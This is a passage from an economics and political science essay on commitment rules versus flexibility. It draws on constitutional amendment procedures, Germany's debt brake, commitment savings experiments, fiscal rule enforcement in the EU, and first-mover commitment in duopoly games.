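In 1979, the political theorist Jon Elster compared adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. By 2000, in *Ulysses Unbound*, he had come to think that people mostly use constitutions to bind others. A majority that expects to lose power has good reason to entrench its policies, and may call this self-restraint. Aghion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model, where people who already know who will hold office may choose a threshold that suits them rather than society.

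This objection is strong against a clause that exists only to stop later citizens from acting on different values. It is weaker against a clause that protects lenders or inventors, because later citizens will also want others to believe their promises. They might still have preferred to choose the terms themselves.

### What amendment rules do in practice

In an influential 1994 study, Donald Lutz tried to measure how difficult it is to amend the constitutions of the 50 American states and about 30 countries. He scored each amendment procedure and found that constitutions with more difficult procedures tended to have fewer amendments. Later researchers had trouble extending his index to other countries.

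In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found no such effect in a study of 790 past and present constitutions. The features of the formal procedure were never statistically significant. Amendment culture, their term for a society's shared attitude to whether amendment is desirable, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

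This measure may capture more than culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the United States gets the lowest possible score because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked an amendment that would have let Congress tax imports. The low score therefore results from a unanimity rule, even though the measure is meant to capture culture.

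Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, also objects that Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, and that the existing indexes of amendment difficulty hardly agree with one another, partly because countries can make amendment difficult in different ways. Of the countries where a single body approves amendments, 89 per cent require at least two-thirds of its votes, compared with only 52 per cent of those where three bodies must approve. An index based only on the size of the majority would therefore rate Bulgaria, which requires three-quarters of one chamber, as much stricter than Denmark, which requires simple majorities in three separate bodies.

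Tsebelis combined these features into one index for 103 democracies and weighted amendments by their importance. Difficult procedures should prevent frequent amendment, while easy ones only permit it, so the amendment rate should vary more among countries with easy procedures. Tsebelis tested for this pattern and for a lower average rate among countries with difficult procedures, and found that difficult procedures do lead to fewer or less significant amendments. This result is more relevant for a planner in a democracy, although countries that distrust change may choose difficult procedures, which could explain some of the effect.

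A constitution that is hard to amend may also be easier to abandon. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that a national constitution has a life expectancy of about 19 years, coincidentally the same as Jefferson's limit. They found that flexible constitutions tend to last longer. But they measured flexibility partly by how often countries amended their constitutions, and countries whose parties can agree on amendments may also be those where nobody wants to replace the constitution. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) notes that the same researchers were optimistic about constitutional design in 2009 but doubtful by the time of the later study. It also cites Britain, where political self-restraint limits constitutional change without a formal amendment rule.

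### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote a limit on public borrowing, the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament. The limit capped federal borrowing, adjusted for the business cycle, at 0.35 per cent of GDP a year and allowed the states none. Amending it takes the same majorities, but an absolute majority of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend it in an emergency. The Bundestag did so for each year from 2020 to 2023.

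*Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules* (Arawatari and Ono, 2026) argues that suspending a fiscal rule should require more than a simple majority. In the model, a governing party overspends on its own voters' priorities because it may lose the next election. A spending cap restrains the party unless its share of seats reaches a threshold. The best threshold is above half, because a party with a narrow majority represents only slightly more people than its opponents do. It is below unanimity, because a party with 90 per cent of seats represents nearly everyone. The best threshold does not depend on the country's level of debt, and, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, it is lower when voters are more polarised.

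The German clause is stricter than its threshold suggests, though, because the emergency has to be outside the state's control and a court can review how the clause is used. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer of 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund.

The larger change came after the election of 23 February 2025. The likely governing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, wanted to borrow heavily for defence because they doubted the United States would keep protecting Europe. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left party would together have 216 of 630 seats, enough to block an amendment. The old Bundestag kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March, so the two parties called it back. On 18 March it passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed. The amendment exempts defence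 spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit, allows the states together to borrow 0.35 per cent of GDP, and creates a 500 billion euro fund for infrastructure and climate protection.

The defence exemption fits Dal Bó's account, since a large shock had persuaded parties that normally disagreed about debt to support it. The infrastructure fund fits less well, because Germany's neglected railways and bridges were an old problem. The two parties needed the Greens' votes, and the Greens obtained 100 billion euros of the fund for climate projects. Buchanan and Tullock count such bargaining as a cost of high thresholds, but it can also be useful. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* finds that requiring a supermajority for deficits can be better than a strict limit or no limit. It also finds that bargaining may improve the result further when the governing majority is small, as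 it was here, with the two parties holding 55 per cent of the old Bundestag.

The same two-thirds threshold would probably have produced a different result a week later. Greece guards against this by requiring two parliaments to take part in any amendment, with a general election between them. Greek voters pay little attention to the proposed amendments in that election, according to *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, but the rule still prevents an outgoing parliament from completing an amendment alone.

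The new German government appointed an expert commission in September 2025 to propose a broader reform of the debt brake. An amendment now needs 420 votes in the Bundestag. The governing parties and the Greens won 413 seats between them, so they would also need votes from the Left or the AfD.

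## First dividing question: how large is the bias compared with what is learned?

In most of these models, the planner should allow less freedom as the agent's bias grows, and more as later information becomes more valuable. Advocates of tight and loose rules can therefore accept the same model and still disagree, because they expect different values for these two quantities. In the budget example, full discretion loses b² and a fixed budget loses the variance of need, so discretion is better whenever the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of need.

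The same holds for saving, where the bias is 1 − β. In the worked case, with needs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, full freedom is better than fixing savings at half of resources if β is above about 0.74. If needs ranged only from 0.75 to 1.25, β would have to be above about 0.86. Of these two arrangements, a saver with a β of 0.8 should therefore have full freedom in the first case and fixed savings in the second, so the choice depends on the spread of needs as well as on β.

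Studies of savers provide the cleanest measurements, because a bank can offer a locked account to randomly chosen customers, but nobody can randomly assign independent central banks to countries.

### Who chooses a locked account

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested such an account with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so a client with no use for commitment had no reason to open it. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28 per cent) of those offered it opened one.

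After a year, average balances had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the group assigned to be offered a locked account than in the control group. This difference was 81 per cent of what clients had held at the start, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Another group received the same sales visit without the offer. Average balances did not rise significantly more in the offer group than in this group, but clients in the offer group were significantly more likely, by 6 percentage points, to raise their balances by over a fifth. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit.

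In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same researchers found that the gain had shrunk to 33 per cent after two and a half years and was no longer statistically significant. Even the clients who had used the account most did not use it repeatedly after the first year. The researchers suggest that clients may need the bank's active help setting a new goal. If so, both temptation and a lack of prompting held back their saving.

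The researchers tested for present bias by asking clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, then repeating the choice for six and seven months ahead. About 28 per cent were more impatient about the immediate choice, as present bias predicts, but 20 per cent were more impatient about the distant one. The researchers attribute the second pattern mostly to noise, so much of the first may be noise too. Women who showed the first pattern were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, again significant only at the 10 per cent level. For men the difference was small and not significant.

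These answers put only loose limits on β. About 9 per cent of clients would take 200 pesos now over 300 in a month, but would wait from month six to month seven to get 250 instead of 200. If they would spend the money as soon as they received it and value every peso equally, their β is below 0.83, but it could be above or below 0.74. Clients with savings or access to credit need not spend the money when they receive it, so their answers may reveal little about when they want to consume.

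Some clients may also have wanted protection from other people. *Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2010) reports that the offer gave married women more say in household decisions, especially those who had little at the start. Their households also bought more goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who locks money away from her husband wants commitment, but her decision is not evidence about her own present bias.

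The trial also did not measure the value of flexibility. No client used the emergency exceptions in the first six months, but this is only weak evidence that locking the money did little harm. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos after a year, so many clients had almost nothing to withdraw.

### Which penalty attracts the most money

An online experiment largely removes the family motive, because relatives cannot easily see either account. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019, *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*) gave 495 American adults 50, 100 or 500 dollars to divide between two accounts. One was liquid and paid 22 per cent interest. The other restricted withdrawals until a date the participant chose, up to a year away. The researchers varied the restricted account's interest rate and early-withdrawal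 penalty between participants.

| Interest on the restricted account (%) | Share deposited with a 10% penalty (%) | With a 20% penalty (%) | With no early withdrawals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 22 | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| 23 | 58 | About 60 | About 60 |

People who have no present bias, or do not know they have it, see a penalty only as a drawback, so they should put nothing in the restricted account if both accounts pay the same. People who know they are biased may deposit more as the penalty rises, because a higher penalty protects more of their money from their later selves. The rise from 39 to 56 per cent is therefore evidence that some participants knew about their bias. When the restricted account paid more, it probably also attracted people who did not want commitment. Higher penalties would have put them off, which would explain why the total stayed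 flat.

A second experiment, with 550 people, gave a similar result. When participants were offered an account with a 10 per cent penalty for early withdrawals, they put 46 per cent of their money in it, compared with 54 per cent when the account allowed no early withdrawals. When they could use both accounts, they put twice as much in the stricter one.

The increase is better evidence than the starting level of 39 per cent, because participants may have used the restricted account partly to please the researchers. One sign of this is that only 4 of the 214 people offered the higher rate chose an unlocking date in the first two weeks, although anyone who did not want commitment could have collected the extra interest by choosing the earliest possible date.

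The experiment also does not show how large the bias is. The researchers offered another group an account that participants could unlock by declaring a financial emergency, which nobody would check. That group put only 45 per cent of the money into it. Participants may have expected to abuse the exception or thought they would seldom need it. The sums were small windfalls, and people with other savings could have met an emergency without touching them, so locking them up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up access to a pension for decades.

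### People who commit and then fail

The minimum-savings theorem assumes a planner who knows β. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studies savers who underestimate their own bias and choose their own penalties.

Suppose a saver who puts aside 100 pesos today can buy something worth 150 pesos next month. If their β is 0.5, they will value it at 75 pesos when the time comes to save, and will save only if the penalty for failing to is at least 25 pesos. If they believe their β is 0.6, they expect to value it at 90 pesos and choose a penalty of 10. This is too small to make them save, so they lose the 10 pesos and would have been better off without the contract. A saver who knows their β is 0.5 could choose a penalty of 25 pesos, but would owe it even if they failed to save because they had lost their job. Savers who understand their bias may therefore avoid a commitment that less self-aware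 savers accept.

John tested this with 913 people near two branches of another Philippine bank. Half were offered an account that required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and charged a penalty, paid to charity, for falling behind. Of these, 27 per cent opened one. Clients chose their own penalty, subject to a minimum, and four in five chose the minimum. Average bank savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, rose by 429 pesos relative to the control group, about three times the effect of a withdrawal lock like the earlier one. But 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted, typically losing about a day's wages.

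Most of these clients probably chose the wrong contract, rather than choosing sensibly and then having bad luck. Emergencies arrived at a rate of only about 3 per cent a week, so bad luck would have spread defaults across the savings period. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, and only 10 lasted beyond five instalments. The timing alone does not show whether they misjudged their self-control or their future income, since either mistake could lead to an early default.

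John's survey provides some evidence for the first explanation. It uses inconsistent choices over time, together with how tempted people report feeling, to identify those who know about their bias. These people were less likely to open the account, and those who did open it chose higher penalties. The finding about penalties is weaker because it comes from only 109 people, all of whom had chosen to open the account.

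The same contract helped other clients. About 45 per cent completed their savings plan, and two-thirds of them signed up in advance for a second round. Success varies widely between commitment schemes. In another Philippine trial, 66 per cent of the smokers who staked their savings on quitting failed the nicotine test. But data-entry workers who agreed to be paid less if they missed targets they had set themselves met those targets 97 per cent of the time. John notes that the workers had large stakes and set cautious targets.

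### Demand as a measure of bias

If present bias is common, people should often pay to restrict themselves, but outside experiments they seldom do. *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (Laibson 2015) explains this with a model of procrastination. In the model, demand for commitment depends on how much the value of a person's time varies, how harmful delay is, how well people understand their bias and what commitment costs. With plausible numbers, the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh the benefits that people perceive.

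In the saving example with a β of 0.8, moving from full freedom to the best savings floor gains the saver only about 0.25 per cent of resources. A fee slightly above that would deter even a saver who knew the exact size of their bias. Low demand for commitment may therefore mean that the bias is small, that flexibility is valuable, that people do not recognise their bias, or just that commitment is a nuisance to arrange.

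High demand is hard to interpret too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that penalised going to the gym too little and contracts that penalised going too much. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Present bias might explain why someone would want a contract to go more, but it can't easily explain why they would want both. Some people probably misunderstood the offer, or accepted whatever the researchers proposed.

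Acceptance also had little connection with separate measures of actual and perceived time inconsistency. When the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. John's account would predict this if awareness makes people doubt that a contract will work. The contracts to go more increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them made people worse off on balance. They also estimate that a subsidy for each visit could have increased exercise as much at a lower social cost.

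This seriously challenges the Philippine result that 28 per cent of clients opened a locked account, since some of them may have accepted for similar reasons. It is less of a problem for the penalty experiment, because people who are merely confused have no obvious reason to deposit more when the penalty is higher.

### From experiments to retirement accounts

A government designing compulsory pensions needs to estimate both the bias and how much people learn later, even if few people would choose to lock up their savings. Beshears and colleagues cite an estimate that for every dollar American households under 55 put into retirement accounts in 2010, they withdrew 20 cents early with a penalty and another 21 cents under exemptions for needs such as high medical bills and disability. The penalised withdrawals may reflect temptation, or needs that the exemptions don't cover.

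*Optimal Illiquidity* gets round this by assuming distributions of present bias and spending needs. In the 2020 version, Beshears and colleagues noted that the simple pair of accounts, one liquid and one locked, is already the most common retirement system in the world. They estimated the best penalty for a third, partly locked account at about 10 per cent, close to the later estimate of 13 per cent. Both estimates depend on the assumed distributions, which the experiments above do not supply.

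The penalty experiment also found that some people foresee their own bias, whereas the calculation assumes that nobody does. The government would not need to make these people lock away as much, but existing data do not show how common they are among people saving for retirement.

A better trial would measure bias and the value of flexibility in the same people. Researchers could ask savers in advance how much they should withdraw after a hospital bill, a lost job or an ordinary month, then randomly assign them locked or unlocked accounts. They would also need to track savers' other accounts and debts. The amount that savers with unlocked accounts withdrew beyond what they had planned for the same circumstances would measure bias by the standard of their own plans. The harm to savers with locked accounts after a hospital bill or a lost job would measure the value of flexibility. Offering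 some people a contract that binds in the opposite direction, as Carrera and colleagues did, would help identify those who had misunderstood. The hardest part would be accounting for needs that only the saver can observe, because researchers could not distinguish withdrawals for those needs from withdrawals due to temptation.

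## Second dividing question: do binding rules hold?

A bank can refuse to release money from a saver's locked account, but a government that has promised to limit its deficit still writes the budget, and it will break the limit whenever it gains more by doing so than it loses from the penalty. Most of the models so far leave this possibility out. Two people who agree about the size of a government's bias may still disagree about how tight its rule should be, because only one of them expects the government to follow it.

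### When a tight rule is worse than a loose one

In the earlier budget example, need was evenly spread between 0 and 1. Suppose the official always wants to spend 0.3 more than the legislature would. If the official cannot exceed the cap, the best cap is 0.4. Now suppose the official can exceed it, but doing so costs the official and the legislature 0.09 each, perhaps because lenders charge the country more interest. An official whose need is more than 0.3 above the cap will break it and spend whatever they like.

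| Cap | How often the official breaks it (%) | Legislature's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, if the official cannot break it | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.7, with a penalty of 0.09 | 0 | 0.072 |
| No cap | – | 0.090 |
| 0.4, with a penalty of 0.09 | 30 | 0.099 |

With this penalty, a cap of 0.4 is worse than no cap. It restrains officials with needs between 0.4 and 0.7, but those with greater needs overspend anyway, and the legislature bears the penalty as well. A cap of 0.7 restrains just as many officials, and nobody breaks it.

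### The best rule when penalties are limited

Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, work out the best rule for a government in this position. The government learns privately how great the need for spending is, θ, and then borrows any amount d it likes. Society can only announce in advance a penalty P for each level of borrowing, up to some maximum. If ω is tax revenue after debt payments and V is the value of the country's future, society's welfare is

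θU(ω + d) + δ[V(d) − P],

while the government maximises

θU(ω + d) + βδ[V(d) − P].

As in the savings model, β is below 1, so the government gives the future too little weight. The penalty appears in both expressions because it hurts society too. If the penalty hurt only the government, and society had a wide enough range of penalties, society could penalize larger deficits more heavily and get exactly the borrowing it wanted.

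When penalties hurt both sides, Halac and Yared find that society should impose either no penalty or the largest one available. Suppose governments within a narrow range of needs all face moderate penalties. As in the minimum-savings theorem, 1 − G(θ) measures the planner's gain from letting an agent with need θ spend a little more. If this gain falls as need rises across the range, society should make these governments' borrowing more alike by having those with lower needs borrow more and those with higher needs borrow less. If the gain rises, society should remove the middle options, which pushes their borrowing further apart. Society can make either change when penalties are moderate, because it can raise or lower them to stop governments from misreporting their needs. A moderate penalty therefore cannot be the best one. The argument assumes that nobody borrows the highest or lowest feasible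 amount, which excludes cases like Ambrus and Egorov's saver, who withdraws everything in an emergency.

If 1 − G falls up to some level of need and rises after that, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Many common distributions, including the uniform and the log-normal, meet this condition. If the maximum penalty is severe enough, even the neediest government obeys the limit that would be best with perfect enforcement, so the penalty is never imposed.

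If the penalty is too weak for that, society can loosen the limit until everyone obeys, or keep it tighter and accept some breaches. The better choice depends on how common severe needs are. In the budget example, where high needs are as common as low ones, the legislature should choose the cap of 0.7, which everyone obeys. If the density of needs instead falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 1, the best cap is 0.5, and the 4 per cent of officials with needs above 0.8 break it. The average loss is then 0.082, compared with 0.086 for a cap of 0.7. If the penalty were four times as large, the best cap would be 0.3 and 1 per cent of officials would break it.

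Halac and Yared prove the general version of this pattern. A country with weaker enforcement should set looser limits and still expect more breaches. A country that strengthens enforcement, for example by creating an independent fiscal council, should tighten its limits at the same time.

A breach therefore does not prove that a rule has failed. Halac and Yared cite an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time, and breach them more often where institutions are weak, where limits are strict and after bad shocks. These three patterns fit the theory. The overall rate is harder to justify, because such frequent breaches would be optimal only if penalties were very weak and most needs were close to the bottom of the range. Many countries have probably set limits tighter than they can enforce.

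### When the penalty is a spell of overspending

Somebody still has to impose the penalty, and a national government usually has nobody above it to do so. Its successors may unintentionally penalize it by breaking the rule too. After Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, the next administration kept ignoring it despite criticism. A government that cares about the country's future may keep to a limit to avoid setting such a precedent.

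*A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) models a series of governments, each of which overvalues spending during its own term but agrees with society about every later term. Each therefore wants its successors to be frugal. In good times, governments keep to a deficit limit because a breach would start a period of overspending, which ends only after some government borrows more than a certain threshold. Because heavy borrowing can make their successors frugal, governments in that period spend even more than their bias alone would lead them to. A temporary bad period therefore deters breaches better than a permanent return to ordinary overspending would.

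Crises cause the switches in both directions. In good times, a severe shock can make breaking the limit worthwhile. In bad times, it can push borrowing over the threshold that restores discipline. Halac and Yared note that waves of deficit reduction in the United States and Europe between 1980 and 2014 tended to begin and end with recessions. This pattern fits their account, but it is only suggestive because recessions also change tax revenues, interest rates and election results.

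In the example Halac and Yared solve fully, good and bad periods arise only if governments are biased enough, because a mild bias would lead to too little future overspending to deter anyone. Their theory also has the same weakness as Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, which is that many patterns of behaviour are self-sustaining. Halac and Yared study the one that is best for society but don't explain how successive governments would come to agree on it.

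### Do fiscal rules reduce debt?

Most studies find that binding rules do hold. Potrafke (2023; journal version 2025) concludes in the survey *The economic consequences of fiscal rules* that rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs and increase economic growth, with no sign that they reduce public investment. Blesse, Dorn and Lay (2023) report that Heinemann and colleagues, in a 2018 meta-study of 30 evaluations, also found that rules make public finances more sustainable. But Heinemann and colleagues warned of publication bias, and of selection bias because governments choose whether to adopt a rule.

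Prudent governments are more likely to adopt a fiscal rule, and they would probably have borrowed less than others even without one. *The fiscal and macroeconomic effects of fiscal rules* (Lehtimäki, 2025) partly deals with this by following countries over time, as Athanasopoulos and colleagues did for central banks. The data cover 106 countries from 1985 to 2021, and the main regressions for debt use 87 of them. National limits on deficits slowed the growth of debt by about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, averaged over ten years, and national rules on revenue slowed it by about 0.8 per cent. National limits on debt itself had no significant effect.

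Rules set by groups of countries, such as the European Union (EU), had larger estimated effects. Shared debt limits and shared spending limits each slowed the growth of debt by about 1.7 per cent of GDP a year, while shared deficit limits appeared to speed it up by about 1.8. The deficit result is probably an artefact, because countries with a shared deficit limit usually have a shared debt limit too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The increase disappears when Lehtimäki tests each kind of rule on its own. Shared spending limits were very rare until the EU introduced one after the financial crisis, so their estimated effect may also reflect other changes in European budgets at the time.

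The regressions also control for the change in each country's budget balance over the same period. Since a deficit limit works mainly by changing the balance, the estimates may leave out much of its effect.

A change in a country's attitude to debt is harder to deal with, because it can lead a government to adopt a rule and borrow less in the same years. Comparing each country with itself over time does not remove this problem. Selection can also work the other way, so that the adopters are countries in trouble rather than unusually prudent ones. Lehtimäki cites a study by Doray-Demers and Foucault which found that many EU countries had to adopt stricter rules in return for financial support after the sovereign debt crisis. *Dynamic Fiscal Rules* suggests that a rule adopted in a downturn, or without broad political support, may work differently from one adopted in calmer conditions. An average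 across all adopters is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a reluctant government adopted a rule.

### Compliance and evasion

The circumstances in which governments break rules give some idea of why they do it. Lehtimäki cites a 2015 study by Hansen, which found that EU governments usually broke the rules because of economic need rather than ideology or political strength. Halac and Yared's model predicts this. But Ardanaz and colleagues found in 2024 that compliance in emerging economies falls in downturns and does not rise again in upturns. Need can explain the fall, but temptation better explains why compliance does not recover.

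A broken rule may still have some effect. Reuter found that governments exceeding a numerical limit still move their budgets towards it, because politicians and the public treat it as a benchmark. If so, compliance rates understate what rules achieve.

They can also overstate it, because a government may meet the limit by shifting its generosity to something the rule does not count. Von Hagen and Wolff found in 2006 that the EU's deficit ceilings were associated with more changes in debt that the reported deficit did not include.

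Arezki, Rota-Graziosi and Le Van (2026), in *On the Unintended Consequence of Fiscal Rules*, look for the same behaviour in tax expenditures, which are exemptions, credits and reduced rates that favour particular activities or groups. If a government subsidises an industry through a tax break instead of a grant, the subsidy does not appear as spending. The tax break still reduces revenue, but in their model the loss comes in later years, so even a deficit limit does not restrict it at first.

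They used data on 205 countries from 1990 to 2024. They compared each group of countries that adopted a rule with countries that had none, weighted so that the two groups' tax expenditures had followed similar paths before adoption. Tax expenditures rose significantly after adoption, and the effect grew until it peaked 16 years later. Limits on spending, deficits and debt all had this effect. Revenue rules had no significant effect, as the model predicts, because a minimum level of revenue also limits tax breaks. However, only 24 countries had adopted a revenue rule, and the estimated effect was still positive, so this difference is uncertain.

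The increase occurred only in countries with good control of corruption. In countries with poor control, ordinary spending rose after adoption instead. Arezki and colleagues conclude that governments try to get around a rule only when they cannot ignore it. This is plausible, but countries with less corruption may also report tax breaks more fully. To check whether better reporting could explain their main result, the researchers dropped the earliest and latest tenth of the data, and the result held. They also acknowledge that a demand for fiscal discipline might lead a government both to adopt a rule and to start measuring its tax breaks.

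This kind of evasion makes a fall in the reported deficit weak evidence that a rule has worked. The evidence that rules reduce debt still holds, because lost revenue eventually adds to debt.

### Europe's rules and the defence clause

The EU has the most developed set of fiscal rules shared between countries. Members are supposed to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and debt below 60 per cent. A country that exceeds the limits enters an excessive deficit procedure, which can end in sanctions, although the EU has rarely used them. *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules* (Lehtimäki and Kraemer, 2026) concludes that the framework has improved average budget balances over the past 30 years. Kraemer works for the European Commission, which monitors compliance.

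A 2024 reform gave each country its own multi-year spending path. The Commission now judges compliance by the growth of net expenditure, which excludes items such as interest payments. New tax cuts also count as spending under this measure, which should make it harder to evade the rules through tax breaks.

The new system soon faced a large shock, and in March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the national escape clause, which lets a country exceed its path in exceptional circumstances if this does not endanger its finances in the medium term. The clause allows extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2026 the EU extended it to measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels. According to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026), such measures can use up to 0.3 per cent of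 GDP a year and 0.6 per cent in total, within the existing ceiling. Nineteen of the 27 members had activated the clause by November 2026.

The Commission argues that governments need flexibility because Russia's war against Ukraine threatens European security and moving to permanently higher defence spending takes time. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, is more worried that governments will have to find savings when the flexibility ends. Social protection, at about 40 per cent of public spending in the EU, is the most exposed item. Heimberger also expects defence spending to add little to growth, partly because Europe imports many of its weapons, and sees public investment in clean energy as a better use of the clause.

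The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, accepted the clause for defence but warned that it "should not become a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening". It asked governments to explain how they would pay for defence later. In June 2026 the board said that the energy measures did not justify looser budgets. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, contrasted the clear emergency of 2025 with the weaker case for energy, according to Agence Europe, and noted that Estonia and Latvia, which had already used their full 1.5 per cent, would be able to exceed it. Several national fiscal watchdogs regard their governments' debt plans as not credible enough, even though the governments formally comply with their spending paths, according to the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026).

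The Commission's assessment of 24 November 2026 partly supports both sides. Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026) reports that 11 countries risked exceeding their limits, seven of them by a wide margin. The Commission also found that Bulgaria and Hungary had not done enough to correct their deficits and could have some of their EU funds suspended. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reports that the Commission judged eight of 17 euro-area draft budgets compliant. The rules still produce warnings and perhaps sanctions, but many governments are not keeping to them.

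Both sides expect heavy use of the clause, so heavy use cannot settle the argument. Escape clauses suit temporary needs, and the need for higher defence spending may not be temporary. The Commission expects defence spending to rise from 1.9 per cent of the EU's GDP in 2026 to 2.2 per cent in 2028, the last year of the clause. Germany faced the same problem with its debt brake and permanently exempted most defence spending. EU governments will have to raise taxes, cut other spending or ask for more time, and asking for more time will be as tempting in 2028 as it was in 2025.

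How governments spend the rest of their budgets would be better evidence. If the clause meets a real need, the countries most exposed to Russia should use it most, their extra borrowing should match their extra defence spending, and their other spending should stay on its agreed path. If the clause is eroding the rules, its use should depend more on how short of money a government is, and other spending should rise too. Researchers would have to check what governments classify as defence, since relabelling ordinary spending as defence would make the two cases hard to distinguish.

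They could also look at how governments revise their plans. In March 2026 the European Fiscal Board saw early signs that some countries were raising their spending paths when growth was better than expected, which a military threat does not explain. They could also compare borrowing costs. An earlier study by Caselli and colleagues found that EU countries that broke the rules paid on average 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more in interest, relative to a safe benchmark, than those that complied. If investors see the clause as a real exception, countries that use it should pay a smaller premium than countries with similar debts that overspend without it.

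## Third dividing question: do others react to the commitment?

Even a rule that is certain to hold may be worth nothing if nobody responds to it. Advocates of waiting tend to think of decisions like the copper mine owner's, which nobody else tries to anticipate, while advocates of early commitment think of cases like the flood plain.

Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how giving up options can help. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. The driver who commits has only lost options, so the whole gain comes from the other driver's response. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from Schelling's account the conditions that the commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must reliably learn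 of it. The driver must also commit before the other does, because if both throw out their wheels, they crash.

### Two firms and an uncertain market

Committing first can therefore be valuable even when waiting would bring useful news. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) applies this trade-off to competition between a few firms. In a small example, two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of a + ε − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and ε is a demand shock with mean zero and variance σ². Each firm fixes its output either before or after ε is known. A firm that waits also sees its rival's output if the rival chose early.

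If both wait, each produces (a + ε)/3 and earns (a + ε)²/9, which averages

(a² + σ²)/9.

If both move early, each has to plan for average demand. It produces a/3 and expects a²/9.

If only firm 1 moves early, firm 2 sees q₁ and ε and produces (a + ε − q₁)/2. The price is then also (a + ε − q₁)/2, so firm 1's expected profit is q₁(a − q₁)/2. Firm 1 maximizes this by producing a/2, which gives it an expected profit of a²/8. Firm 2 earns (a/2 + ε)²/4, which averages a²/16 + σ²/4.

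If a = 10 and ε has a variance of 9 (for example, if ε is equally likely to be 3 or −3), a firm's expected profits are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival moves early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 12.11 | 8.50 |
| Firm moves early | 12.50 | 11.11 |

Moving early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms move early and earn 11.11. They would have earned 12.11 if both had waited.

With enough uncertainty, neither firm gains by moving early. If its rival waits, a firm profits more from moving early only when a²/8 exceeds (a² + σ²)/9, which means the variance σ² must be below a²/8, or 12.5 here. If its rival moves early, moving early too is more profitable until the variance reaches 7a²/36, or about 19.4. Between these values each firm wants to match the other, so both may wait or both may move early, depending on what they expect. Above 19.4, waiting is more profitable whatever the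 rival does.

### Whether the rival can see

The lone early mover earns more only because its rival sees the high output and cuts back. Suppose firm 1 had to move early but firm 2 could see only ε, not firm 1's output. Firm 1 could no longer influence firm 2, so it would produce 3.33 instead of 5 and expect a profit of 11.11. Firm 2 would expect 13.36, much more than the 8.50 it expects when it can also see firm 1's output. Good's theorem does not apply to firm 2, because firm 1 changes its output when firm 2 can see it.

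The advantage may be fragile even if the rival can see the leader's move almost perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the slightest noise in observation eliminates it. Huck and Müller tested this with a simple game that had the following payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the standard amount |
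|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces the standard amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader should produce a lot. The follower will then produce little, and the leader will earn 4.80 instead of 3.20. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the leader will produce a lot, it will treat any other signal as an error and produce little regardless. But then the leader would rather produce the standard amount and earn 6.40. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both produce the standard amount, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

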